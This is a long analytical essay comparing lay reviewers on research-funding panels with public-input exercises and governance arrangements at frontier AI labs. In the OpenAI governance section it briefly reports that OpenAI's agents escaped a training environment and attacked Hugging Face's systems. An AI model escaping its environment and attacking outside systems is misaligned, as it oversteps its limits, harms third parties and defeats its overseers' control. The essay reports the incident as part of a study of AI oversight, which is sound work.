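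PCORI then dropped the scientists-only first step. Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analysed five later rounds, from 2013 to 2015, in *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*. In those rounds, 254 scientists, 139 patients and 142 stakeholders reviewed 1,312 applications. On a scale from 1 (best) to 9, the scientists' scores before discussion averaged 4.9, while the patients' and stakeholders' scores each averaged 4.2. The non-scientists were therefore more generous than the scientists, whereas in the first round they had seemed more critical. PCORI funded 121 applications, and was more likely to fund those that any of the three groups had rated highly for their potential to improve care.

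PCORI's panels formally only advised. Its board of governors approved the awards until July 2022, and its executive director has approved them since then (PCORI 2015, in a note added later). But non-scientists held about half the panel seats, their scores counted towards the average, and enough applications were near the funding line that some grants almost certainly depended on those scores. This is inferred from the arithmetic, because Forsythe and colleagues did not recalculate the results without the non-scientists.

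Treem, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, did calculate how counting lay reviewers' scores would have changed the outcome, for a much smaller scheme at the University of California, Irvine. In 2016 the university received 53 applications for pilot grants of $25,000 to $30,000, and community reviewers scored 42 of them. Scientists' scores alone decided which 19 went forward. If the community scores had counted, four of the 19 would have been different, though the scientists' 14 highest-rated applications would all still have gone forward. The two groups' average scores for overall impact differed by only 0.07.

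### How a few scores move an average

The way panels calculate scores helps explain these results. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which reviews applications for other funders, used a scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, in steps of 0.1, and averaged all the reviewers' scores. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* reports that its panels had a median of ten reviewers and that 11 per cent of applications were funded. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* reports that these panels have more recently added one or more consumers as full voting members.

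Suppose a panel has ten scientists and two consumers, and there is only enough money to fund applications with an average score of 2.0 or lower. Three invented applications show what effect the consumers' scores can have.

| Application | Average of ten scientists | Score from each consumer | Average of all 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.05 | Loses its grant |
| B | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.98 | Gains a grant |
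| C | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.72 | Funded either way |

For application A the scientists' scores add up to 19.0 and the consumers' to 5.6. The total is 24.6, and dividing by 12 gives 2.05. The general rule is:

change in average = (consumers ÷ all reviewers) × (consumers' average − scientists' average)

Two consumers among 12 reviewers move the average score by a sixth of the gap between the two groups' averages. For application A the gap is 0.9, so the average moves by 0.15, enough to cross the funding line. To keep application C from being funded, the consumers would have to average more than 4.5, close to the worst possible score. Two lay votes therefore matter only for applications near the line, but when a scheme funds one in ten, many good applications are near it.

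By this formula, an average gap of 0.7 at PCORI, where non-scientists made up half the reviewers, lowered the combined score by about 0.35 before discussion. But if they had been equally generous to every application, the ranking and the winners would have stayed the same. Lay scores change which projects win only when lay reviewers rank them differently from the scientists.

### Incompetent or captured?

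Wolpert and Berg expected lay people to misjudge technical questions, but in Cambridge two scientists who had taken opposite sides both praised the board. George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, said that it had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself", as The Harvard Crimson reported. His praise carries more weight because the board had ruled against him. Matthew Meselson, who headed Harvard's biochemistry department, was also impressed. The members asked a question they could handle, which was what would happen if the scientists were wrong, and did not try to settle the biology. They therefore demanded trained staff, health checks and someone to report to.

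Lay grant reviewers have shown similar restraint. At Irvine the community reviewers said little about the scientific approach and concentrated on how the projects were put together and presented. PCORI required its patients and stakeholders to score only the criteria they might know something about. For scientists, patients and stakeholders alike, the best predictor of the final score was the scientists' rating of technical merit. An application with poor methods was therefore unlikely to win just because patients liked its purpose.

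*Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) reports 925 survey responses from PCORI reviewers. About 20 people commented that patients and stakeholders lacked technical expertise, and a third of those were patients or stakeholders themselves. More than 90 per cent of every group thought the non-scientists' input valuable. These figures probably overstate the approval, since people who volunteer as reviewers and answer the funder's survey are likely to be sympathetic to the process, but few scientists seem to have seen the panels as a threat to rigour.

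Agreement with scientists is a poor measure of lay reviewers' competence, because scientists often disagree with one another. In one Canadian trial that the systematic review covers, a committee of 11 experienced researchers and pairs of reviewers judged the same 32 proposals. Their funding decisions matched only modestly (0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A better test would be whether the projects that lay reviewers favoured produced more useful results. None of the eight innovations in the systematic review had been tested this way, and Fleurence and colleagues called for a long-term evaluation of the research PCORI funded.

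One concern about capture is that campaigners will take the lay seats. Taverne made that complaint about the British biotechnology commission, and he could have made it more strongly about the breast cancer programme, where only an organisation could nominate a consumer. But advocates on a panel are a problem only if they distort its decisions. The survey evidence that consumers and scientists gave similar weight to merit suggests that most did not. An advocate on a breast cancer panel also has little to gain for her cause by backing a weak project, since every application is about breast cancer. The risk would be greater on a panel that divided money among diseases.

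Capture by the host institution is at least as likely. All the community reviewers at Irvine had some existing relationship with the institute whose grants they judged, and most had advanced degrees. They ranked influencing which topics won money among their weakest motives for taking part. Such reviewers will rarely challenge the institute, which limits what the study shows about lay people in general. Cancer Research UK, a charity, draws its panel members from a trained pool. *The value of the patient and public contribution* credits the pool with giving members the understanding and professionalism the work requires, but the pool also favours people who already know how research committees behave.

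Sullivan's method in Cambridge dealt with both dangers better. He appointed people with no side in the dispute, the universities had no part in choosing them, and the board went dormant after it reported. But Cambridge Day's account suggests a different danger, because the scientists who favoured the research presented the more polished case. The available data also supported them, so their case may simply have been better.

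### Do lay voters come to think like scientists?

The opposite objection is that lay members learn the scientists' habits so well that their votes add nothing. A consumer reviewer who wrote for CDMRP found the first proposals daunting but soon "had the routine down pat". She came away understanding how to write a grant application and confident that researchers were hard at work. The programme's mentors teach newcomers the routine, which may make them more likely to pick up the scientists' habits.

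At PCORI, scientists, patients and stakeholders each changed their scores for more than half of the applications after discussion, and the three groups' scores moved closer together. One patient explained that technical merit "prevails" because a study that cannot work wastes the money. Fewer than ten patients and stakeholders complained that scientists dominated the conversation, though people who had given way without noticing would not have complained. At Irvine, a panel of scientists and a mixed panel discussed the same four proposals. The mixed panel marked down three of them, and only scientists spoke in favour of changing a score.

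But agreement after a discussion can also mean that the consumers persuaded the scientists. In the earlier example, ten scientists had given application A an average of 1.9. Suppose one consumer points out that patients in the study would have to travel to the hospital every day for a month and would drop out. Four scientists each worsen their score by 0.4, and both consumers settle on 2.1. The scientists now average 2.06 and the whole panel 2.07, so the application loses its grant. Anyone who saw only the final scores would conclude that the consumers had deferred to the scientists.

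The PCORI surveys suggest that scientists and other reviewers influenced each other. In every round, more than 80 per cent of each group said that other reviewers had affected their final scores. Between May 2014 and February 2015, the share of scientists who strongly agreed that the potential to improve care was very important to their scores rose from 62 to 77 per cent. Over the same period, the share of stakeholders who strongly agreed that technical merit was important rose from 60 to 77 per cent. The influence was not equal, though, as the scientists' view of technical merit remained the best guide to everyone's final score.

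*Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications* (Sorrell, McArdle and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,561 scores for 280 shortlisted applications to Britain's National Institute for Health Research. The reviewers were not in the room when the funding boards made their decisions. The study measured how well each type of reviewer's scores predicted those decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Subject experts' scores reached 0.64 and health economists' 0.57. Public and patient reviewers influenced the boards about as much as the others did, but no single reviewer's opinion counted for much.

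Cancer Council NSW, an Australian charity, has tried to prevent conversion altogether. Under its *Consumer Review Guidelines* (2024), trained consumers independently score a separate form, which applicants must write in lay language. They see neither the full scientific application nor its ranking, and they don't know who the researchers are. The charity therefore gets a lay judgement that no scientist has shaped. But the consumers also cannot challenge the scientists in person, and in the example above, application A lost its grant more because of a consumer's remark about daily travel than because of either consumer's score.

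## Who decides in frontier AI labs and what public input has changed

No company that trains the most capable AI models has given lay people the kind of vote that patients had at PCORI. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, executives and directors decide whether to train and release a model. Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public how models should behave, and company staff have decided what to do with the answers. These exercises led to one principle in the rules for Anthropic's Claude models and some clearer wording in OpenAI's rules. No exercise on record has asked the public which research a lab should pursue or whether a model is safe enough to release.

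### Who can stop a model

All four companies have written safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they must have in place before they continue with a model that has those abilities. The companies can revise these frameworks. Since January 2026 a Californian law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but it does not require developers to apply for a licence, as a British clinic must before it creates an embryo.

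Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, elects some of its directors. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority eventually. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether safeguards were good enough, and had to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead. The trustees' main power, however, was choosing directors, who can replace the chief executive. That choice will matter more if outside shareholders start pressing for profit. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began marketing its first public share offering on 10 November 2026. The trustees also comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of what the company says will be annual assessments against its charter, ends with a commentary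 from the Trust.

OpenAI has the clearest formal arrangement for stopping a release. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own framework would allow it. OpenAI accepted this arrangement in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews test results and advises the executives, who decide.

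The committee's independence is less clear. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment that campaigners published a year after the agreement, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, six weeks before the deadline for adding a director who sat only on the Foundation's board. The campaigners also complain that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, shortly before July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The campaigners are hostile to OpenAI, but the incident does expose a gap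 in the committee's best-known power, because halting a release does not prevent harm that a model causes during training.

Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no comparable outside body. Under the 2025 versions of its framework, councils of Google and Google DeepMind staff review the response when a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Meta's February 2025 framework commits the company to stop developing any model whose risk it judges critical. Senior managers make that judgement after hearing from researchers inside and outside the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot overrule him.

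Outside evaluators have begun to work inside the labs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangements cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. OpenAI would find it embarrassing to ignore a damaging report, so the assessors may well have influence. But they are specialists, like the panel that reviewed the SPICE balloon test, and they inspect models rather than license them.

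Some of the people with formal power would count as lay under the loose rule used by Britain's fertility regulator, which excludes only those who have practised or paid for the work in question. Anthropic's first trustees, named in 2023, included the heads of two global health organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two executives from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both of its boards. But nobody appointed any of them to bring the view of an ordinary citizen. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, and company directors are more like stakeholders because they have duties to the company.

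### The public exercises

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot | Shaped the terms: one principle |
| OpenAI's democratic inputs grants, 2023 | Ten research teams, each with its own participants | How the public could set rules for AI | No traceable effect |
| Meta and Stanford forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should inform and talk to people | No traceable effect |
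| Meta and Stanford forum, 2024 | About 900 people in five countries | How AI agents should treat their users | No traceable effect |
| OpenAI's pilot studies, by early 2025 | About 1,000 people | Model behaviour | No traceable effect |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers was best | Shaped the terms: wording only |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Their hopes and fears about AI | No traceable effect |

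The verdicts use the same four questions as before.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. In 2023 this was a list of principles. During training, a model judged which of two answers better fit a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and further training reinforced the kind of answer it chose. Changing the principles could change the model, so the list was an easy place for public input to have an effect.

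Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, to train a language model on principles gathered from the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, it was the first such model. They were reporting on their own project, since Huang and Siddarth founded the non-profit and their co-authors worked at Anthropic.

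A survey company recruited a sample that matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match by race because its tools did not track race. Screening questions removed people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the request to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

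Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution could not bring about, which left 275 statements and 38,252 votes. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some AI agents can now send email, so the same proposal today would be a serious policy question.

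The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by what the researchers call group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose that group A is three times the size of group B, and that 95 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B agree with a statement. About 86 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A second statement that 86 per cent of each group agreed with would have the same overall support but a score of 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. The method protects a minority group from being outvoted, but it also removes any principle on which the two groups seriously disagree.

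The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's, because they thought a similar length would make training more likely to work. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on impartiality, on answers that are easy to understand and on the needs of people with disabilities. It also described behaviour to encourage, rather than behaviour to avoid, more often than Anthropic's did.

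Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, down to the random seed.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as judged by paid raters | 6 points (± 9.1) | 8 points (± 9.2) |
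| Harmlessness, as judged by paid raters | 0 points (± 8.9) | 22 points (± 8.9) |
| Bias test covering nine social categories | Less biased in all nine | More biased in all nine |

On the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The bias result is more impressive because the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in every category, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which the public had stressed. But only one model of each kind was trained, so some of the difference between them could be ordinary variation between training runs.

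When the researchers put political questions from opinion surveys to both models, the answers of the one trained on the public constitution were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, which would fit the participants' call for impartiality. They seem to have wanted a neutral chatbot rather than one that shares their views.

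This was a research model, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one. But when it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise, asking Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. The change passes all four tests, because Anthropic recorded it, made it after the vote, had no such principle in its earlier list, and named the exercise as the source. Claude 3 would have come out anyway, so the public shaped only the terms. It did so through one principle out of dozens, which Anthropic's staff chose.

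Anthropic has since changed the constitution's format. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a long document that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules, and describes it as Anthropic's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. The change may be good for the model, but it makes another exercise like the one in 2023 harder to run. Participants can vote on short principles and staff can insert the winners, but nobody has shown how a thousand people could jointly amend a long explanatory document.

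### Grants and forums

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments, offering ten grants of $100,000 each in May 2023 for designing democratic ways to set rules for AI. Close to a thousand teams applied. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a related event at which Siddarth and Huang set out their ideas. The ten winning projects ranged from online discussions run by AI to methods for turning people's values into training data. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind it, and no rule or model has a documented link to any of them. They did lead to a "collective alignment" team, which OpenAI announced in January 2024 to build a system for gathering public views. This fits Juengst's argument for ELSI grants, that funding people and methods brings benefits later.

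Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose method is closer to the Danish consensus conference than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has tried. Researchers poll a representative sample, give them balanced briefings, have them talk in small groups and question experts, then poll them again to record their considered views. Meta first used the method in 2022, on bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. A forum on AI chatbots followed in October 2023, with participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They were willing to accept chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

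The 2024 forum extended the method to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and covered agents that remember their users and act on their preferences. In 2025 several companies, including Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, joined Meta in a Stanford forum on AI agents with participants in the United States and India.

The organisers wrote the proposals that participants rated, so the public had less control over the questions than a Danish panel did. But participants rated particular options, as they did in the British nanotechnology workshops, and a company choosing among such options could use the ratings directly. Meta did not tie any of its forums to a particular pending decision, and no change to a Meta model or rule has a documented link to them.

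### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI staff write the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Some are hard rules, mostly meant to prevent serious harm, that users and developers cannot override. Others are defaults that apply until someone asks for something different. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a group drawn from departments such as research, product, safety, policy and law approves the final text. The company also credits many changes to public feedback, including complaints, criticism and organised exercises to collect it.

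The first organised exercise was small. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, reports pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI said the studies informed some of that month's changes but did not say which, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

The second exercise, in 2025, is much better documented. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

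That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the rankings pair by pair, random guessing would have produced 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI also selected the prompts, and it admits that it had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may have biased the model's interpretation of the rules towards what people like. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

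OpenAI turned those gaps into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher's version included subtler points, such as how a model should treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally but did not show the final versions to the participants, whereas some of the British workshop members had checked the contractor's findings.

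LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main outcomes of OpenAI's public survey. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants had supported allowing more political content tailored to individuals and erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI refused the first and put off a decision on the second. OpenAI credits the survey for the clarification, so the survey counts as having shaped the terms. However, OpenAI defines a clarification as a change of wording that fits its existing principles, so by that definition the survey did not change the company's policy.

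### Interviews and the revision of 2026

The largest public input exercise published in 2026 had the least to do with rules. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited its users to talk to an AI interviewer about how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews in 70 languages. The participants were people who already used Claude and chose to answer. One technical support specialist described losing a job to AI, but someone who refuses to use AI would not have been interviewed. The Public Benefit Report cites the interviews as examples of what people want. They have no traceable effect on a model, and Anthropic did not ask its users to choose between policies.

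OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the models' growing abilities as the reason, since a model that takes more consequential actions needs judgement in situations its instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), describes OpenAI as writing the document and setting the boundaries, and lists no public exercise among the reasons for the changes. Now that the rewrite is done, OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

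The link to the 2025 survey is therefore weak. The new text keeps objectivity as a strong default, which the survey participants largely supported, but OpenAI's rules already included that default before the survey. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The hardest limits, called red lines, did not change. OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. It classed most of what it removed as guidance on style, but Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and a lay panel might well have had a view on that.

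### Behaviour, research and risk

The public exercises were about model behaviour partly because the companies deal with behaviour and dangerous abilities in separate documents. OpenAI's Model Spec covers how a model should act, and its Preparedness Framework covers dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require. OpenAI has run public exercises on the Model Spec but none on the Preparedness Framework. Even within the Model Spec, OpenAI says that public proposals to change a rule are less likely to succeed the higher the rule ranks.

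The closest thing to a public exercise on risk took place in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans ranked the AI risks that concerned them most. OpenAI was a partner in the exercise, which was one of the "Alignment Assemblies" that the Collective Intelligence Project set up that year and mentions in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. A lab could have used the ranking to decide which dangers to study first, but not to settle whether a particular model may be released. No OpenAI threshold or research budget has a documented link to it.

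The public's views did conflict with a lab's decision about risk once, over political content tailored to individuals. Participants in OpenAI's survey wanted a looser rule than the company did. OpenAI refused because the same permission, used millions of times, could allow mass manipulation, which nobody could see by comparing four answers to a single prompt. Wolpert would probably have seen this as support for his argument that lay people lack the knowledge to judge, and for this survey the argument is fair. OpenAI concedes that participants judged behaviour in isolation and did not weigh one principle against another, but those limits came from the survey's design. The Danish panels and Stanford's forums gave people time, witnesses and opposing arguments, and OpenAI could have put the danger of mass manipulation to its participants and asked them again.

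In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI also moved a rule that is close to a safety decision. The rule requires agents to control the side effects of their actions, such as deleting files the user still needed. It used to be at the highest level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, but users can now override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see it demoted, though the change may make little practical difference because of what users could already do. No public exercise had covered the question. The 2025 participants had ranked written answers, which could not show how much freedom they would give an agent.

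## Which lessons carry over to AI labs

How much a model would help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact, though it is hard to measure. Deciding how much of that risk to accept in exchange for the model's benefits is a value judgment, and virologists have no special standing to make it. Most of a lab's important decisions involve both facts and values, and lay members have more to offer on the values.

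Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, uses a similar distinction to decide what to ask of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and agree on recommendations. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes specialised knowledge and must be done quickly. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly could limit their powers in advance.

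| Lab decision | Technical part | Value part | Evidence from the earlier bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | What an answer does when millions of people receive it | Which uses are acceptable | Some: the Danish panel on genetic tests for job applicants |
| Acceptable risk | How likely and how bad the harm is | How much risk the benefits justify, and who should bear it | Some: the Cambridge and Roswell Park boards |
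| Release conditions | Whether a safeguard works | How much cost and delay it justifies | The most: Cambridge's ordinance and the US guidance on family studies |
| Research priorities | What is feasible | Which problems deserve the money | Moderate: EPSRC's nanotechnology call and PCORI's grants |
| Pace | How fast abilities will grow and what rivals will do | How much benefit to postpone for safety | Almost none |

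The evidence is best for release conditions because the earlier bodies mostly attached conditions to work that was going ahead anyway. On research priorities, lay people chose between projects that scientists would have been happy to do. The only case where they may have closed off a line of research is the Danish Parliament's refusal in 1987 to fund work on modified animals, and the panel's part in that is uncertain. On pace, the closest example of lay members delaying research is the Cambridge moratorium, but elected councillors imposed it before the board existed. No lay body in any of these countries slowed a whole field.

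### A release decision with inconclusive tests

Suppose a lab wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It gives the model to 30 volunteers with no training in biology, gives another 30 only a search engine, and asks everyone to plan a harmless procedure that is about as difficult as a dangerous one. Nine people in the first group succeed (30 per cent) and six in the second (20 per cent). The lab's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points or more.

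The measured gain is 10 points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 22 points either way. The model may be no help, or twice as helpful as the framework allows. To cut the margin to 10 points, the lab would need about 140 people in each group and, say, six more weeks. A rival plans to release a similar model in four weeks.

If the lab has no other evidence, the chance that the true gain is above 15 points is roughly one in three. Suppose also that the larger trial would settle the matter. Then the lab should wait if:

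chance the model is over the threshold × harm of releasing it > chance it is under × cost of a needless delay

If there is a one in three chance that a release is wrong, anyone who thinks a wrong release is more than twice as bad as a needless six-week delay should want to wait. If further evidence reduced the chance to one in twenty, a wrong release would have to be more than 19 times as bad to justify waiting. Specialists can debate the probability, but deciding how much worse a wrong release would be means judging whose losses matter and by how much, and a lab that earns money from the release shouldn't make that judgement alone.

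The earlier bodies would each have handled this differently.

A group like the ELSI Working Group could see the full results, because its seven specialists could sign a confidentiality agreement. It would notice within days that the trial was too small and recommend a bigger one. The lab could ignore the group, dismiss it or rule the question outside its remit, as the genome centre's director did when the real group wanted to speak about race and intelligence. The group would be more useful for later models, because it could pay for research into how to measure this kind of help. ELSI paid for the cystic fibrosis trials in much the same way, though their results took about seven years to reach medical guidelines.

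A Danish panel would come too late, because recruitment and preparation take months. Its hearings are also public, so the lab could not discuss which steps the model had helped with. But a panel could meet a year earlier to consider how sure a lab should be that a model is safe before releasing it. Its witnesses might include a biosecurity specialist and a doctor who hopes the model will speed up research on a rare disease. The panel might propose that when tests cannot rule out a dangerous result, the lab should sell only to customers it has vetted. Because Danish panels write their own questions, it might also ask why the threshold is 15 points, even if the lab would rather not discuss it. The panel's report would not be binding, and the Danish record suggests that it would have an effect only if a majority in a legislature took it up.

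A British-style dialogue, with 160 people over three workshops, could rank the lab's options: release to everyone, release to vetted customers, or wait for the larger trial. EPSRC did something similar with its six nanotechnology topics, and a lab could likewise act on the ranking directly. A dialogue takes months, so the lab would have to ask about a type of release before it had a particular model to sell. The main weakness is that the lab would write the options and a contractor would write the report. If the lab left out "do not release", participants could still say it, but the ranking would not include it, and the lab would owe them at most a reply.

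Only a body like the Cambridge board could deal with this release. The original board spread a hundred hours of testimony and deliberation over four months, but a new board could fit them into two and a half working weeks. Its members could read the lab's confidential test reports and hire their own consultants. They would probably ask, as the original board did, what would happen if the scientists were wrong. They might then allow release to vetted customers, on condition that the lab logs suspicious requests, reports them to a named official, finishes the larger trial within six weeks and withdraws the model if the result is bad. The lab can withdraw the model only if it runs it on its own computers, because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, once they are published.

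Such a board would also need the backing of an outside authority like the Cambridge city council. If a lab appointed the same people under its own authority, they could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but the lab could release the model anyway.

### How AI labs differ from the earlier programmes

The earlier programmes were mostly publicly funded, which gave taxpayers a claim to be heard, while private investors fund most frontier AI. But people whom research could harm also have a claim, whoever pays for it. Cambridge regulated Harvard and MIT, both private universities, because an accident would have harmed its residents. The same argument applies to a lab whose model might help someone start an epidemic. Private ownership does make a voluntary panel less secure, because the company that created it can abolish it.

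Shareholders may object to delay, although they didn't when Anthropic announced in November 2026, less than two weeks after its stock market listing, that it had put off training its next model. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, to $98.85, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay was short.

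Labs also keep their methods and many of their test results secret from rivals, which is an obstacle to a public hearing but much less of one to a small board. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who have roughly the same access as employees. A nurse or a retired judge who signed the same agreement would be no more likely to leak a trade secret. The greater danger is that the public could not tell what the board had done, as happened with Roswell Park's board. A lab's board could publish its votes and reasons and leave out only the technical detail.

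Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a description of exactly how a model helps with a weapon could help an attacker. Xiyue gives this as one reason to keep assemblies away from technical incidents. In the example above, however, lay members need the two success rates, the margin of error and an account of what each safeguard does, but not the procedure. Whoever summarises this information for them could slant it. A Danish-style oversight committee could vet the summary, provided that some members were critics of the lab with clearance to see the original results.

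The most common objection is that lay bodies would be too slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If labs release new versions every few weeks, a lay body can't review all of them. But it could write the rules in advance and examine only the disputed cases, much as Britain's fertility regulator sets policy and leaves licences to committees.

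A waiting period would give it time to do so. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The Cambridge board's hundred hours would fit easily into that. They would fit into the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment only if members sat for about seven hours every day. Both waiting periods restrict only the use of a model for research, so a lab could still release it to customers in the meantime.

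### Competition and the delays that labs have accepted

The Human Genome Project gave up its plan for a patchwork of donors within months of the appearance of a private competitor, Celera, and each frontier AI lab has several competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. If that is right, a lay panel that asked one lab to wait would usually be overruled.

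But some organisations have waited. Harvard and MIT held back their experiments during the Cambridge moratorium, and EPSRC postponed the SPICE balloon test.

In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*) but disabled both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The administration lifted the restrictions after a few weeks (ABC News 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). Anthropic complied with a binding order it disagreed with and was still able to go public that November.

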